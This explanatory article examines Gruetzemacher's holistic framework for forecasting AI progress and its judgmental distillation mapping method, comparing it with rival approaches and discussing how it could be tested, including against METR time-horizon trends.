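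The two frameworks differ most in where their numbers would come from. Brundage wanted to estimate the effect of each cause from historical data, so that a change in funding would change the forecast. But he did not fit a model, and he acknowledged that researchers had so far described many elements of progress only in words. Gruetzemacher fills such gaps with expert opinion, so a map can include technologies that have no history. But the links on the map may be wrong in ways that no data can yet reveal. Brundage cites a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that predictions about AI based on explicit models have generally done better than those based on intuition. JDM is hard to place in that comparison because it has an explicit structure but takes its causal links from opinion.

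Brundage would derive scenarios from a finished model, whereas Gruetzemacher uses them both to build the map and to plan from it. In unpublished work from 2018, Brundage later tried to bring scenarios and expert judgement into formal models. Gruetzemacher takes this as a sign that forecasters need to combine methods.

The frameworks are compatible in at least one respect, since organisers could add investment to a JDM map as its own node, estimate its effect from data where they have any, and ask experts about the rest.

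### The next round and the same evidence

After each round, organisers use the qualitative results of JDM and updated indicators to write new questions and forecasts. For example, if experts gave very different dates for "language understanding" because they had different abilities in mind, the next year's question could name a specific test. The paper describes no similar feedback from the planning stage, although planners might well discover something that should change the map, such as a likely law that would delay a technology.

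When the process is repeated, organisers may count the same evidence more than once, a risk the paper does not discuss. One researcher might answer the survey, give an interview and correct a trend line, and might also have written some of the publications used in tech mining. A year later, the same researcher might agree with a map based partly on those answers. The organisers would then have several inputs that agree but might reflect only one person's opinion.

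Suppose a panel's average forecast in any one round has an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors in any two rounds have a correlation of $\rho$. If organisers average $n$ rounds, the error of the result has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 6 years, four independent rounds would reduce the error to 3 years. If the same people answer each time and the correlation is 0.8, the error falls only to 5.5 years. Organisers who treated those rounds as independent would be far too confident in their map.

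Organisers can reuse experts as long as each new forecast replaces the old one, since forecasters should revise their forecasts in light of new results. The returned material is also mainly qualitative, so organisers need not average old dates with new ones. But experts who see the old map first may stay too close to it. A fixed panel could also make one group's shared bias look like a stable consensus. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had found that people at the HLAI conference gave noticeably earlier dates than other researchers.

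Organisers could ask for each expert's forecast before showing the previous map, and then ask what had changed since the last round. They could also record which people and data lie behind every input, to notice when two inputs have the same origin. It would be better to keep most of the experts each year than to replace the whole panel, because with a new panel nobody could tell a change of opinion from a change of membership. Organisers could also recruit a few new experts each year who answer without seeing the map. If the newcomers' dates differed widely from those of the returning experts, the organisers would have reason to doubt the returning experts' agreement.

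## How the framework has been used, tested and criticised

Gruetzemacher ended the 2019 paper with a plan for testing the framework. A team would first run a small version of the process, including some forecasts that would resolve within one to three years. Good early results would justify paying for a full version. If the forecasts were no more accurate than those from existing methods, the team would have to judge whether the process had at least improved planning, and might change the framework. He wrote that work towards this was under way, but he does not appear to have published results from such a pilot.

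### What a three-year test could show

Gruetzemacher does not discuss how much a pilot could reveal about judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) itself, which might be very little. Most technologies likely to arrive within three years would be at the start of the map, where existing methods such as Delphi supply the dates, so accurate forecasts there would mainly be evidence for those methods. To test the new parts of JDM, the links and the simulation, the team would need short chains of developments that could finish within three years, such as a benchmark result that depends on two others.

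The team would also need many forecasts. Suppose it gives each of 20 independent developments a 70 percent chance of happening by a deadline. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 14 will happen, give or take 2. If the true chance is only 50 percent, about 10 will, again give or take 2, so a result of 12 would fit either case. With 80 developments, the expected numbers are 56 and 40, give or take about 4, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

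A typical JDM map would have 6 to 20 technologies, many of which would not be due within three years. Those that were due would tend to succeed or fail together, because the map links them. One pilot could therefore show that JDM was very bad, but could hardly show that it was slightly better than a survey. Gruetzemacher also suggested testing the method's parts separately and trying it in other fields, where answers might come sooner. Both would provide more forecasts to score.

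### What the dissertation demonstrated

Gruetzemacher's 2020 dissertation is the closest the framework has come to being tested. According to its abstract, he demonstrated a survey, interviews, the Delphi technique and bibliometric analysis, which looks for patterns in publications. He also developed and demonstrated two new scenario mapping techniques, presumably JDM and the workshop for mapping paths to AGI. He believed this was the first demonstration of a holistic forecasting framework on any subject. He attended more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for the research, according to his profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

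The abstract mentions forecasts from two of the techniques but doesn't name the techniques or give any dates. One may be the 2018 survey. Gruetzemacher submitted the dissertation in July 2020, too soon for predictions about the coming years to have resolved.

A month later, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recommended studies to verify the framework and one rival design, since both "have yet to be demonstrated in practice". Gruetzemacher was the paper's lead author, and it also cited his dissertation for a fuller account of his techniques and how to apply them. The two statements are compatible if the dissertation demonstrated the techniques separately and nobody had yet run the whole cycle for an organisation that planned from the results. The quoted wording might also be left over from an earlier draft, as the authors had last checked several of their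 web references in February.

In either case, a demonstration can show only that experts will answer the questions and that a team can turn the answers into a map. Validating the method would require comparing its forecasts with what happened and with cheaper methods' forecasts of the same events.

### What other forecasters thought in 2020

In his dissertation, Gruetzemacher used the Delphi technique to create a research agenda for AI forecasting, which became *Forecasting AI Progress*. He and his co-authors invited 32 people, most with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen took part: five academics, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government.

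In the first round, participants answered four open questions, including which research questions and methods the field should prioritise. The organisers merged the answers into lists and invited anonymous comments on them, but received only two minor ones. Twelve participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. They could skip items, and many did. These are some of the average scores for methods:

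| Method | Importance | Feasibility | People who rated its importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (statistical and judgmental) | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Expert adjustment | 3.80 | 4.60 | 5 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 | 9 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |
| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 4.38 | 9 |

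Hybrid methods received the highest importance score of any method, but this is weak support for the framework. Only six people rated them, and their lead over extrapolation is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. "Hybrid" here also means any mixture of statistics and judgement, including one with no scenarios, map or repeated rounds, so someone could give hybrid methods the top score and still think JDM is a bad idea.

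Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that the people who chose to take part were probably not a representative sample. Five of the 15 had never published on the subject and were all helping to develop forecasting platforms, such as prediction markets. This makes the low scores for markets and tournaments more surprising, though the published averages do not show which participants gave low scores.

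In 2019 Gruetzemacher relied mainly on expert judgement, informed by data, but the 2020 paper concludes that statistical methods seem more promising, with judgement as a useful addition. Expert adjustment, in which people correct a statistical forecast, fits both views and had the highest feasibility score of any method. JDM's interviewers would also be using it when they showed experts a trend line.

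Participants rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important research question (4.62). They also considered it important to learn how effective long-term forecasting can be (4.10), but gave that question only 2.13 for feasibility, against an average of 3.35.

The agenda weakens part of the original case for JDM, the five-year limit on superforecasting. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues pointed out that the limit came from research on geopolitics, whereas Moore's Law had been a strong guide to progress in computer chips for nearly 50 years. They also thought that producing timelines for many AI scenarios, which is close to what JDM is supposed to do, would be welcome but was probably too difficult.

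They also warned that AI experts are few, and that inexperienced researchers who question them badly may make them unwilling to take part again. A process that needs many experts every year would have to be especially careful about this.

### Tetlock's tournaments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues accepted only one rival proposal as a holistic forecasting framework, the full-inference-cycle tournament. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments gave rise to superforecasting, proposed it in a 2017 grant application to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, but did not receive the money.

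In an ordinary tournament, the organisers set the questions and score participants on accuracy. Tetlock wanted to reward more of the reasoning around a forecast, including finding informative questions and explaining the answers well. Participants could then use what they learned in one cycle to choose better questions for the next.

Like Gruetzemacher's process, a tournament would be repeated and would collect reasons as well as numbers. Its advantage is built-in scoring, which would provide evidence about accuracy over time without a separate pilot. But a tournament can score only questions that resolve, and separate questions don't show how one technology leads to another.

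An organisation could use each design to offset the other's weakness. It might take two linked technologies from a JDM map and ask tournament participants how likely the later one is to exist by 2030, first if the earlier one arrives by 2028 and then if it does not. If the two answers were almost the same, the forecasters would be doubting the link. Only one of the two conditions would come true, so a single pair of forecasts would prove little, but accuracy scores from many pairs would help test the links that JDM's later dates depend on.

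### A map without dates

Published criticism of the framework is scarce. Gruetzemacher himself noted that it is costly and gives facilitators wide discretion. Other authors have cited the 2019 paper but have not necessarily used its method.

The closest work to an application of the framework is *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone. They share Gruetzemacher's objection to forecasts that give only dates, and they agree that Delphi and maps of related milestones might help, but they designed their own method instead of using JDM. Gruetzemacher had thanked Cremer for comments on the 2019 paper and had worked with Whittlestone on defining transformative AI.

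Their "canaries" are early warning signs, named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Experts list milestones on the way to an important event and draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck that blocks the way to something important.

To illustrate this for human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines had described the main limitations of machine learning. They turned the limitations into milestones and drew the arrows themselves. Their three candidate canaries were:

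- representations that separate a system's concepts so that it can recombine them
- memory that a system can reuse flexibly
- the use of concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

The map has no dates or probabilities. Cremer and Whittlestone allow for numbers in narrow fields with more evidence, but warn that numbers might create a false sense of certainty on very broad questions. This warning also applies to JDM, which is meant for such questions, though they don't direct it at JDM. JDM's simulation would produce an equally neat spread of dates whether the links came from experiments or from guesses.

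They also recommend asking experts only about what they know. Machine learning researchers understand the limits of the methods they use every day, but that does not qualify them to list the milestones towards human-level AI. The organisers can work out milestones from the limits researchers describe, and can ask developmental psychologists or specialists in animal cognition about the order in which abilities develop. JDM's interviewers could do the same, but they would find it harder to recruit experts on how strongly one unbuilt technology depends on another.

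Leaving out dates also has a drawback, since a regulator who sees a canary needs to know how much time is left. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that progress after a canary could be very rapid and suggest adding timescales in future work.

Some canaries would also be hard to recognise. On their map, better representations underpin mathematical reasoning, so an improvement in representations would be a warning sign of progress in mathematics. Language models have since done much better at mathematics than forecasters expected, but an outside observer could see the test scores far more easily than any earlier change in the models' representations.

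Cremer and Whittlestone raise the danger that any map showing which advances would make many others possible could guide researchers towards those advances and speed up the developments it was meant to warn about. An organisation that published a JDM map would take the same risk, even if it kept its detailed planning scenarios private.

### The role-playing game

Role-playing games are the part of the framework with the clearest record of use. Gruetzemacher worked on one with Shahar Avin and James Fox, and they described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). The game, Intelligence Rising, later attracted paying clients, although about half the games covered in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) were unpaid. In 2024 its developers transferred it to a British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay.

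This shows that people will take part in such games, and that some will pay for them. It isn't evidence for the rest of the framework, because the games can be played without a JDM map. The Delphi participants had rated games as easy to carry out but among the least important methods for forecasting AI progress.

### Forecasting practice in 2026

Some of Gruetzemacher's recommendations have since become more common, though others may have reached them independently. In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues recommend combining forecasts with scenario planning. They argue that decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts, partly because they cannot learn from a probability alone how their own choices would affect the outcome. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment strategy.

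The review also finds that AI forecasting still has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration, and that influential models need independent testing. Other approaches are therefore poorly tested too, though some have a partial record that JDM lacks, including the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

Sarma and colleagues also had language models write most of their text, while people supplied the outline, checked the facts and directed the revisions. A similar approach might reduce the work involved in JDM, as a team could use models to prepare material for each expert and summarise interviews. The team would have to check the results closely, because the models that drafted the review sometimes invented references, confused separate concepts or overstated how confident a source was. An invented reference is fairly easy to catch, but a summary that overstates an expert's confidence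 in a causal link could change the map without anyone noticing.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues say that annual assessments like Gruetzemacher's will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several indicators in real time.

Measurements by the evaluation group METR support them. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours that December. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. It also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

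At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that certain events should make planners reconsider longer timelines, such as an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks. If the trend continued, a horizon of 27 hours would reach two working weeks, or about 80 hours, in less than six months. An organisation that updated its map every November could miss this until the next round. It could keep the yearly interviews but update the map's indicators every month, with an agreed threshold for calling experts back early.

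### Are data still scarce?

METR's results are also relevant to Gruetzemacher's premise that forecasters have too little data to rely on statistics. Time horizons are closer to his ideal indicator than computing power is, because they measure what a model can do in units of human working time. The data cover only a short period but already show a clear trend.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line to predict, correctly, that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had a single rating scale for people and machines, and a definite opponent to beat. Time horizons provide a common scale for software work, but no particular length of task marks the arrival of transformative AI.

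The premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, at least for near-term forecasts about software. Forecasters can now extrapolate a fairly direct measure of ability and may need experts mainly to identify what could interrupt the trend. They still rely more on judgement to decide how long a horizon would be enough to reshape society and whether progress on software will carry over to other work.

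Good data may also become harder to collect. To measure a horizon of several weeks directly, evaluators would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task, or else estimate how long the work would take them. If models become too capable for the available tests to measure, the trend line will become less reliable when planners need it most, and forecasters will have to depend more on the kind of expert judgement that JDM was designed to collect.
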